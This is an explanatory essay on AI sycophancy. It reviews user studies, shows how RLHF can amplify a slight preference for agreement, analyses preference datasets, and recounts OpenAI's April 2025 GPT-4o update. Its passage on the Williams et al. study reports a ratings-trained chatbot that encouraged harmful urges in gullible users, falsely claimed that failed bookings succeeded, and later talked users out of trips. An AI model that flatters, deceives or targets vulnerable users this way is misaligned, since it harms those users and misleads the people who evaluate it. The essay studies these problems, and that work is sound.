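Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison because, they explain, readers often took neutral replies as approval. This is a practical problem for any developer that wants its model to stay out of a quarrel, since users may assume there is no objection if the model doesn't raise one.

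Tone may account for some of the preference. In the first experiment, half the replies were impersonal and half sounded like a close friend. Taking the user's side raised the likelihood of using the chatbot again by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale when the replies were impersonal, but the 2025 figures imply a gain of only about 0.26 when they were friendly. The gain in trust in the chatbot's integrity fell from 0.61 points with impersonal replies to roughly zero with friendly ones. Only the result for integrity remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Warmth isn't the whole explanation, since both chatbots in the live conversations were instructed to be polite and empathic, and people still preferred the one that agreed with them.

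### A candid chatbot against three agreeable ones

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the agreeable chatbot with a fairer alternative. They made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version had instructions to judge claims on their merits, disagree respectfully where appropriate and change its position only for new evidence or a good reason. The ordinary version had no special instructions about its manner. The mildly sycophantic version looked for reasons the user might be right and raised concerns very gently, while the strongly sycophantic version put agreement ahead of accuracy.

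Before recruiting participants, Naveed and Fain tested the four versions. On a set of general-knowledge questions, all four answered between 53% and 54% correctly. On another set, after a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with 82% correct, the ordinary one with 60%, the mildly sycophantic one with 45% and the strongly sycophantic one with 9%. The instructions had changed how readily the model gave up a correct answer, with little effect on its general-knowledge accuracy.

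In the first user study, 200 people each talked with one of the four versions about proposals for stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version lower than each of the others, by 0.7 to 0.8 points for respect and about half a point for satisfaction. They also rated it half a point lower than the ordinary version for trust. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these ratings.

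The study had only about 50 people per version, and its estimates typically have a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, so it could easily have missed a small advantage or disadvantage from extra flattery. Satisfaction also had little room to improve, since the ordinary version already scored 4.4 out of 5.

The policy discussions had no answer key, unlike the questions in the earlier tests, so the people who gave these ratings were not choosing falsehood over truth. Naveed and Fain say they cannot tell whether people objected to the disagreement or to how the chatbot expressed it. Participants became less confident in their opinion in 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% with the ordinary one. This difference fits either explanation. Some participants may have found losing confidence unpleasant, even where they had been too confident before.

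A second study tested whether candor helped users in ways they might not have recognized. In it, 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about a noisy neighbor, and revised them after getting feedback from one of the four versions. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic version. According to an AI grader, drafts improved with every version, and the final emails did not differ significantly in quality. The tasks were easy, so candor may have had little to add. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the less popular chatbot always serves users better.

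### Decisions with money at stake

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested the opposite change by adding flattery to an ordinary chatbot. They also studied the kinds of decisions that interest economists rather than personal conflicts. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included estimating a tax bill, dividing money between savings and a stock fund, and giving money to a stranger. Most decisions involved real money, such as a $3 bonus for a correct answer.

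For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made their final choice right away, after a few minutes talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after a few minutes talking to one with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. They opened each conversation with an editable, prewritten message that included their leaning. Each participant went through all three conditions several times without knowing how the chatbots differed.

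Even without the extra instruction, the chatbot tended to agree with users and flatter them, and about 62% of the arguments it raised supported the side they already leaned toward. The instruction increased that share to 77%.

Conlon and Schwardmann then measured whether these conversations drove people further in the direction they already favored. Consider the decision about giving money to a stranger. Some people start out leaning toward a large gift and others toward little or nothing, and the gap between their average final gifts shows how far apart the two groups end up. If the chatbot simply reinforces what people think, the gap should widen. In the researchers' notation, the change in the gap is

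ΔPolarization = β₁ − β₂

where β₁ is the chatbot's effect on people who lean toward the higher choice and β₂ is its effect on those who lean toward the lower one. To combine all 30 decisions, they measured each in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chatbot.

The ordinary chatbot lowered the first group's choices by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the second group's by 0.103. This narrowed the gap between them by 0.22, roughly a fifth of the gap of about 1.03 without a chatbot. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions and showed no clear tendency to widen for moral questions or matters of taste. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart.

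The size of the effect depends partly on how the three decisions with only two options are analyzed. In those decisions, people who change their minds at random also bring the groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' confidence instead of their choices for these three, the overall effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations, which is still a narrowing.

There is some evidence that moving away from an initial leaning was an improvement here, though it isn't always. In decisions with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those who had not. This is probably because a chatbot can lean toward the user's side and still mention something she had overlooked. For example, an entrepreneur who hears three reasons to go ahead and one warning about the cost of couriers may learn more from the warning.

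Extra flattery removed most of this benefit, leaving the gap between the groups about the same as with no chatbot. The more sycophantic chatbot also reduced errors less than the ordinary one, though the difference was not always statistically significant, while making people more certain of their choices. A user's confidence after a conversation is therefore a poor guide to whether it helped.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later decision. The more sycophantic version did slightly worse on all three measures:

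| Measure | Average over all chats | Effect of extra flattery | Effect of the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

The last column compares GPT-5.2 with the older GPT-4o; the researchers assigned the models at random. In this setting, a developer would gain far more from a better model than from adjusting how much the model flatters users.

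The effect on wanting the same chatbot again falls just short of statistical significance, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 3 points to roughly no change. This is good evidence that people did not seek out extra flattery here, but only weak evidence that they avoid it. The chatbots usually kept their replies to about two sentences, so encouragement could easily crowd out information. This may have made flattery look worse than it would in a product that writes several paragraphs and has room for both.

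### Have models become more flattering?

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether models have become steadily more sycophantic, as one might expect if users kept rewarding extra flattery. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but 35 were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as one-sided as the version with extra flattery.

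The earliest models were somewhat less one-sided than later ones. Since 2024, one-sidedness has trended only slightly upward, too little to distinguish from no change. At that pace, models would take about ten years to match the more sycophantic version. Ratings of how much the models agreed with and flattered users also showed no significant trend.

This is evidence against an escalating race to flatter users, at least in the first reply to a question about an economic decision. The market may still exert pressure, because sycophancy would also stay level if developers had already found the amount of agreement that users like best.

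### Agreement up to a point

The experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest. People rated a chatbot that condemned them below an agreeable one, and they rated a candid chatbot below an ordinary one. Making an ordinary chatbot more flattering did not raise its ratings in one experiment and lowered them slightly in the other. These results would all follow if users liked agreement up to a point and ordinary chatbots were already near that point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest the same explanation for their own results.

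Suppose that approval falls with the square of the distance from the amount of agreement users like best. A chatbot one step from that amount loses 1 unit of approval, and a chatbot four steps away loses 16. This would explain why a modest increase in flattery barely changes approval while a sharp turn toward criticism lowers it a lot. Now suppose that user welfare follows the same rule but is highest four steps further toward candor. A developer that maximizes approval would leave welfare 16 units below its peak. Moving one step toward candor would reduce approval by only 1 unit and raise welfare by 7.

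The numbers are invented, but two conclusions don't depend on them. First, a developer can be pandering heavily even when users show no preference for more flattery. Second, the first steps toward candor may reduce approval only slightly, provided ordinary chatbots are near the amount of agreement users like best. No experiment here compared an ordinary chatbot with a slightly more candid one, so nobody knows how quickly approval starts to fall as a chatbot becomes more candid.

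Whether users prefer flattery probably also depends on the subject of the conversation. Someone estimating the tax on a bonus wants the right number, and encouragement alone won't help her. Someone describing a fight with her sister has her self-respect at stake, and there may be no clear answer to check the advice against. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may have more influence where people's identity or ego is involved. The moral decisions in their study were about how generous to be, not whether participants had treated somebody badly. The lunch plan involves both practical stakes and ego, because the entrepreneur has savings to protect and is proud of her idea.

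The difference between what people say and what they choose probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues only asked whether people would use the chatbot again, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann gave the choice a real consequence. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable, and those ratings had no consequences. The incentive was also small. The researchers acted on the choices of only 1% of participants, and the choice only determined which chatbot they would talk to for a few minutes.

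Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment used both kinds of chatbot, while those in the other experiments used only one. Someone who has used only one chatbot cannot tell what a different one would have added. A person who has had several conversations with both kinds may notice that some were more informative than others, even if she can't say why. People who consult a chatbot about an important decision usually don't make such a comparison, unless they put the same question to two products.

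The experiments also leave open which kind of pandering would work. People in Cheng and colleagues' studies rated the agreeable chatbot higher for both ability and integrity, and they called it objective or unbiased about as often as they did the one that condemned them. They seem to have been mistaking agreement for good judgment more than knowingly choosing praise, so a developer catering to that preference would be practicing informational pandering. But people who enjoy a compliment may also convince themselves that it was accurate. None of the teams corrected people's beliefs before asking for their preferences, so the results can't separate the two motives.

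### Who wants more agreement

An average can hide opposite preferences among users. Suppose that extra flattery makes a quarter of users 10 percentage points more likely to keep a chatbot and the rest just over 5 points less likely. The average would be a loss of 1.5 points, the same as Conlon and Schwardmann found. A developer with a single model for everyone would have no reason to add flattery, but a developer that could identify the first group would have a strong reason to flatter them.

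Researchers have not yet found a group of users with an especially strong preference for flattery. Cheng and colleagues tested whether age, gender, personality, experience with AI or attitudes toward it changed how much people favored the chatbot that took their side. Some of these traits went with higher or lower ratings in general, but none significantly changed the preference for agreement. This is only moderate evidence that no such group exists. Detecting a difference between two equal halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size, and a smaller group would be even harder to find.

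There is slightly more evidence on who is easily influenced than on who likes being flattered. In the imagined disputes, agreement did more to convince people with a favorable view of AI that they were right, but this pattern did not hold when people discussed their own conflicts. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users, and found the conversations considerably more useful and enjoyable. Chatbots therefore don't seem especially likely to lead frequent users deeper into their own opinions, though this is weak evidence about the smaller number who rely on a chatbot for companionship. People who named flattery as a drawback of AI responded to the ordinary chatbot in much the same way as everyone else.

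The same person may also want different things on different occasions. Before each decision, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or save the conversation for a later decision. Participants were more likely to want help with complicated decisions and those with a correct answer, and less likely to want it with moral ones. If people use chatbots mainly in this way, the demand for usefulness should limit flattery. But many people also bring chatbots their personal troubles. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey of American singles in which nearly half of those under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice.

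Researchers at MIT are studying whether different people do better with different amounts of agreement. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, the team separates two things that most experiments have mixed together: moving the answer itself toward what the user believes, and adding praise and reassurance without changing the answer. The researchers vary both in the chatbot's answers, and they ask users how confident they are at the start and how much sycophancy they recognize. They aim to measure the quality of the resulting decisions as well as how far people's opinions shift. They suggest that a nervous new employee might benefit from encouragement and that an experienced manager might trust a blunter assistant more.

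Praise that doesn't distort the facts could make some users more willing to hear them, which would both win approval and benefit those users. But the amount of praise a person rates most highly may not be the amount that leads her to the best decisions, and a developer that adjusts its chatbot to each user's ratings would find only the amount she rates most highly.

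## How ratings train a model to agree

Most people in these experiments preferred extra flattery only slightly, if at all. Even a slight preference can make a model strongly sycophantic, because training does not reproduce preferences in proportion to their strength. When a developer trains a model to win votes, the model can learn to agree almost every time.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

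Suppose a reward model has learned from thousands of votes on business plans, and the encouraging answer won 55% of its comparisons with the candid one. The formula that converts scores into predicted votes, known as the Bradley-Terry model, also works in reverse. If *p* is the share of comparisons that the encouraging answer wins, its lead in score is

gap = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

At 55%, the gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20 points.

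The developer then uses reinforcement learning to raise the model's scores. If the score were all that mattered, the model would end up giving the encouraging answer every time, because it always scores higher. It could also drift toward odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The standard objective, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, is to maximize

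average score − λ × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become, averaged over the answers the new model gives. The weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes this distance.

This trade-off has an exact solution. Multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(score/λ), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. With only two kinds of answer, the odds of an encouraging one become

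new odds = starting odds × e^(gap/λ) = starting odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/λ)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the model's odds of being encouraging by the odds in the votes raised to the tenth power. The votes favored encouragement by 55 to 45, or about 1.22 to 1, and that ratio to the tenth power is about 7.4. A model that was encouraging half the time therefore becomes encouraging about 88% of the time.

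The penalty keeps the rate from rising past 88%. Moving from 50% to 88% raises the average score by 0.077 points and incurs a penalty of 0.033, for a net gain of 0.044. Moving from 50% to 100% would raise the score by 0.100 but incur a penalty of 0.069, for a smaller net gain of 0.031.

The table shows how often the model ends up encouraging for other vote shares and penalty weights, again starting from half the time.

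| Votes for the encouraging answer | λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |

With a weight of 1, the model gives the encouraging answer exactly as often as voters preferred it. Any smaller weight exaggerates the voters' preference, whichever answer it favors. If the candid answer had won 55% of the votes, a weight of 0.1 would have cut encouraging answers to 12%.

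### Why real training can differ

The calculation assumes that all encouraging answers get one score and all candid answers another, that the reward model matches the votes exactly, that training reaches the best possible trade-off, and that the votes are the only source of reward.

Developers usually have signals besides user approval. OpenAI, for instance, combines it with signals for correctness and safety. If a correctness signal took 0.3 points off an encouraging answer that rested on a mistake, that answer would trail by 0.1 points and its share would fall to 27%. The developer sets the weight of each signal, so the votes alone don't determine the outcome.

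The result also depends on the starting model. If the model encourages bad plans only 1% of the time, training has very few such responses to reinforce, and the same votes would raise the rate to about 7%.

Answers of the same kind also vary in quality, and a few excellent corrections can outweigh a general preference for encouragement. Suppose an encouraging answer wins 60% of the votes against each of nine candid answers but only 1% against a tenth, which explains the problem superbly. The encouraging answer wins 54% of the votes overall, but the candid answers have a higher average score. Training would then favor candor, provided the model can produce the superb explanation often enough for training to reinforce it.

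Shapira and colleagues derive their results for unlimited data and perfect optimization. A real reward model learns from a limited number of votes and makes errors, which training may exploit. Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several answers and showing the user the highest-scoring one. In the simplified example, four answers from the evenly split model would include at least one encouraging answer 94% of the time. An encouraging answer would be shown even if it scored only slightly higher than the others, so with this method even a 51% preference has a large effect.

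Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that accepted the user's error and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the accepting replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, which were the majority.

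### Where the claim comes from

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the main source for the claim that human preferences cause sycophancy. Ajeya Cotra and others had already suggested this, but Sharma, Tong and their colleagues, nearly all at the AI company Anthropic, looked for the cause in the human ratings themselves.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworker votes, and used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. It then fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which answer the crowdworkers preferred. The model was right about 71% of the time on new pairs, roughly as often as a large reward model trained on the same votes.

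No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, but truthfulness also helped. Adding about 6 points to an even chance gives roughly the 55% in the worked example. An effect of this size could therefore produce a strong habit of agreeing, or training could cancel it by rewarding truthfulness.

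In a second test, Sharma and colleagues took 266 common misconceptions and compared a persuasive answer endorsing each one with two truthful answers, a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction over the endorsement, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

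This was a demanding test because each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. It suggests that a developer can make candor much more popular by having its model explain what is wrong. For example, the model would show the lunch entrepreneur the cost of each lunch instead of just calling her plan unsound.

Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they used the Claude 2 reward model to improve answers. During reinforcement learning, the model gave more biased feedback on users' favorite arguments and repeated more of their mistakes. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a different starting model, the picked answers were less likely to repeat users' mistakes or adopt their wrong answers. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

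### What three sets of votes reward

In an October 2026 study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues revisited the question using a method that separates warranted agreement from sycophancy. They graded answers from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, and checked whether the answer people chose was more agreeable than the one they rejected. The gap in the last column is the first percentage minus the third.

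| Votes | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the gap in favor of agreement was about 14 points when the user had made a valid factual claim. This counts against the simple explanation that people reward flattery and models learn to provide it.

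But a weak preference can matter once training amplifies it. The study's counts imply that when exactly one of the two answers wrongly agreed, that answer won about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The first two figures are at least as large as the preference in the worked example, but they don't isolate the effect of agreement, since the winning answer may also have been clearer or more detailed.

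People also disliked the opposite error, challenging a valid claim. When exactly one of two answers in Chatbot Arena did this strongly, it lost about three-quarters of the time. The preference is sensible, but a reward model could learn from it that challenging users generally loses votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly argue that datasets full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree too readily.

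The three sets of votes differ most when a user is wrong about a moral question or a personal dispute. In these cases the gap was +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, +3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters usually judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues predict that such votes will favor agreement most, because people who ask a question based on a mistaken belief will often still hold it when they judge the answer. The thumbs ratings that developers collect from users have the same weakness.

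The comparison doesn't cleanly test that prediction, because the datasets also differ in their questions, models and number of answers offered. The problem also appears in Community Alignment, where the gap among American annotators was +10.1% for false factual claims, though this figure is based on only 375 comparisons.

The results for high-stakes questions are harder to explain. If people enjoy agreement but also want to avoid serious mistakes, the gap should shrink as the stakes rise. It shrank from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF but grew from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena. This may be because people voting on their own high-stakes problems are more attached to their views. Or the voters may not realize how much is at stake, since an AI grader assigned the stakes.

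The grading is imprecise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other AI graders, and any two of the three chose the same answer as more agreeable, or both called it a tie, only 54% to 61% of the time. With all three graders, the gap was still positive in every dataset and smallest in Community Alignment.

All the authors did this work at Meta, which trains its own chatbots and has an interest in showing that preference data is mostly sound. Three of them, Yasha Sheynin, Smitha Milli and Maximilian Nickel, also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the best results. The team has released its code, so others can check the analysis. A more basic limitation is that the researchers examined the votes but did not train a model on them.

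### Agreement without votes

Human votes are expensive, so developers also use AI graders that score answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant rubrics could encourage sycophancy. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics rewarded it anyway. The one for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

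For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with that rubric and another with a rubric that stressed the opposite. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the others 36.9%, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference had been 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing when training ended. It was in the same direction for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

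This experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. The researchers searched thousands of values for ones likely to favor sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. Compared with a neutral rubric, the chosen values raised inappropriate agreement by only 2 points. The rest of the 2.95 points came from the opposing rubrics, many of which explicitly rewarded correction.

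Training a model to sound friendlier can have a similar effect, even when nobody scores its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), describes how the team took 3,667 exchanges from real conversations, rewrote each reply in a warmer style meant to keep the same content, and trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies.

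On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The difference was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 12 when the user also expressed an emotion. But the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test. They seem to have kept their knowledge but used it less when a user might not welcome the answer.

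Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations with replies in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone does not explain the warm models' loss of accuracy. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had effects similar to those of warmth training, but weaker and less consistent.

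Voters could therefore make a model more sycophantic without choosing a false answer. If they prefer a friendly tone and training makes the model friendlier, it may also agree with users more often when it shouldn't. Warmth and accuracy can be compatible, since a developer could write training examples in which a kind reply still corrects the user. But the experiment suggests that a developer can't assume a change in tone will leave the content of the answers unchanged.

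### Answers that depend on who is asking

Many chatbots now keep notes about their users. To measure how such notes affect agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages from fictional people, each containing a claim that called for correction or at least caution. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% to 29%. All 14 models became more agreeable, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

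A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to a match between the profile and the message. A long earlier conversation in a fictional person's voice raised agreement by about 2 points, even when someone else was now asking. A long exchange about science and mathematics lowered agreement slightly. The profile's effect also shrank when a long conversation came between it and the message.

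These profiles were tidier than the notes a real chatbot collects, and the researchers wrote the messages to suit them, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller. The models had already finished training, so the effect didn't require new ratings. Earlier training on votes may have taught the models to use personal details in this way, but the experiment doesn't test that.

Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from people who signaled that they did not want disagreement, compared with 14% of messages from people who invited it.

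Ratings can teach a model to make much more harmful distinctions between users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. Most of the simulated users rewarded good advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to act on the urge, and the background notes for those few hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the therapist.

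Even when only 2% of users were of this kind, the model learned to recognize them and encourage the harmful behavior, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The other 98% offered little protection because the training formula applies separately to each prompt. If the model can tell the two groups apart, its response to a message depends on the ratings from people who send that kind of message, however few they are.

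In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false claims stopped, but the chatbot began talking people out of making the trip.

The researchers designed these users to reward bad behavior and gave the model clear clues about who they were, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens with real people. It does show that a developer could miss the behavior. On standard tests of sycophancy, the model that had learned to target 2% of users scored no worse than before training. A developer could also miss it in an A/B test that reported only average ratings, since nearly everyone would still be getting good advice.

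### How far ratings explain sycophancy

Ratings probably account for some of the sycophancy in today's models, but nobody has measured how much. In two of the three sets of votes, unwarranted agreement won slightly more often than it lost, and training can greatly magnify a preference of that size. OpenAI has also linked one sycophantic update of GPT-4o to its use of user feedback. But Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and rubrics, warmth and user profiles can each increase agreement without new votes.

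Developers that train on ratings still seem to have a lot of control over how sycophantic their models become. In the Meta study, Gemini 2.5 Pro without a profile agreed inappropriately with 48% of messages, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with about 3%. Both models date from 2025, and developers commonly train on human preferences in some form, so the size of the gap suggests that such training doesn't inevitably lead to sycophancy. The other qualities a developer rewards, and how heavily it weights them, may matter more than whether it uses ratings at all.

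A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on all the votes and one on all except those in which unwarranted agreement won. The difference in sycophancy between the two copies would show how much the excluded votes cause. A developer with its own ratings could run this test privately. If it found a large difference and kept using all the votes because users liked the result, it would be pandering.

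## How engagement and retention targets favor agreeable models

A developer that leaves every user vote out of training can still end up with a more agreeable model through its choice of which version to release. Developers often build several versions of an update. If users come back more often to the versions that agree with them, a developer that releases the version with the highest return rate will tend to release an agreeable one. This is true whether that version learned from friendlier examples or became more agreeable by accident during training.

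Choosing updates by how often users return can make a model more agreeable, even if each choice has only a small effect. Suppose a developer builds five versions of each update and releases the one with the highest return rate, and return rates have a modest correlation of 0.3 with agreeableness. The highest of five normally distributed results is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the released version will on average be about 0.3 × 1.16, or 0.35, standard deviations more agreeable than the average version. If the developer builds each update on the last release and the versions keep varying as much as before, the model will be about 1.7 standard deviations more agreeable after five updates. The correlation is invented, but OpenAI did make five major changes to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in about a year. A developer can stop the drift by measuring sycophancy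 and rejecting versions that show too much of it.

### How OpenAI chose the April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and later linked the update to user feedback. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers built many versions with slightly different training recipes, and that OpenAI A/B tested the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from a version that employees called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

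The Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. According to a member of the team, it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh the judgment of a few experts against favorable test scores and user data. It launched HH because of the positive user signals, withdrew it within days and called the launch the wrong decision.

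Whether this was pandering depends on what OpenAI knew. OpenAI says that some testers found the model slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overrode a specific warning rather than a vague one, which is much closer to pandering.

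Users may have returned for reasons other than the flattery, since the update also changed the chatbot's memory and gave it fresher information. OpenAI had found each change beneficial on its own, but believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An A/B test compares whole models, so a developer may have to accept an unwelcome trait to get a welcome one. OpenAI faced the same trade-off when it reversed the update. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered the March version it restored too sycophantic, but an older one would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

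Evidence from GPT-4o's earlier development links user signals to engagement more directly. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues. The report describes prerelease versions that OpenAI had trained heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers. These versions improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but the public liked them far more than the company expected. One person who worked on the model called the resulting rise in daily users a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too heavily could make the model unsafe. The account relies on unnamed employees' recollections, which don't separate flattery from other qualities that users liked.

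A/B tests also measure return rates far more precisely than rare harm. In a sample of conversations from after August 2025, OpenAI's safety team found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. If a developer gave each of two versions to 10,000 people, it would usually detect a difference of two percentage points in the share who return each day. But only about seven people in each group would show such signs, and if one version raised that number to ten, the developer couldn't tell the increase from chance.

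OpenAI has since promised to treat personality and other behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results look good.

### What each way of charging rewards

How much a developer gains from keeping people in conversation depends on how it makes money. Suppose a flattering style leads a user to send 100 more messages a month, and each costs half a cent to answer. With a flat subscription, the extra messages cost the developer 50 cents and bring in no revenue. If a renewal is worth about $7 after costs, the style covers that cost only if it raises the chance of renewal by at least about 7 percentage points. If the developer instead earns one cent per message from advertising, it makes a 50-cent profit on the extra messages even if the user is no more likely to stay.

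Subscriptions reward whatever impression the user has when the bill comes, and advertising also rewards each extra message. The pressure from subscriptions can still be strong. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 and still had trouble with subscribers leaving. A company in that position has a strong reason to release whichever model version keeps them.

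A developer that charges per request earns more from a longer exchange, but its customer can see the cost on the bill. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that charges per call. A student may gain from a long conversation, while an engineer who needs a quick answer would prefer a short one. The paper adds that a therapy chatbot can prolong conversations by validating the user's feelings while delaying her progress.

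In Shirali's model, users decide deliberately whether to start a conversation, but impulse determines how long they stay. Suppose an affirming style keeps a user talking for 30 minutes, and a challenging style, which helps her more, keeps her for 10. If she accepts whichever style the system offers, the affirming style produces three times as much engagement. A system that maximizes engagement will switch to the challenging style only if she refuses the affirming one more than two-thirds of the time, which brings its average below 10 minutes.

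By refusing, she also gives up conversations that would have done her some good. Refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead to count the better conversations she will get later. Shirali proves that users who look less far ahead than some critical point end up serving the system's target instead. Shirali assumes that the system already understands how users behave, so the model describes a developer with a great deal of data. An extra click to register disinterest would make the user's task much easier.

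Companion apps make money from conversation itself, through subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising. Their users come for friendship, romance or emotional support, so they usually have no task to finish that would make a short visit a success.

### What OpenAI says it optimizes for

OpenAI said in August 2025 that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product had worked. It introduced break reminders for long sessions. It also argued that its interests match its users', because people whom ChatGPT helps will stay subscribed.

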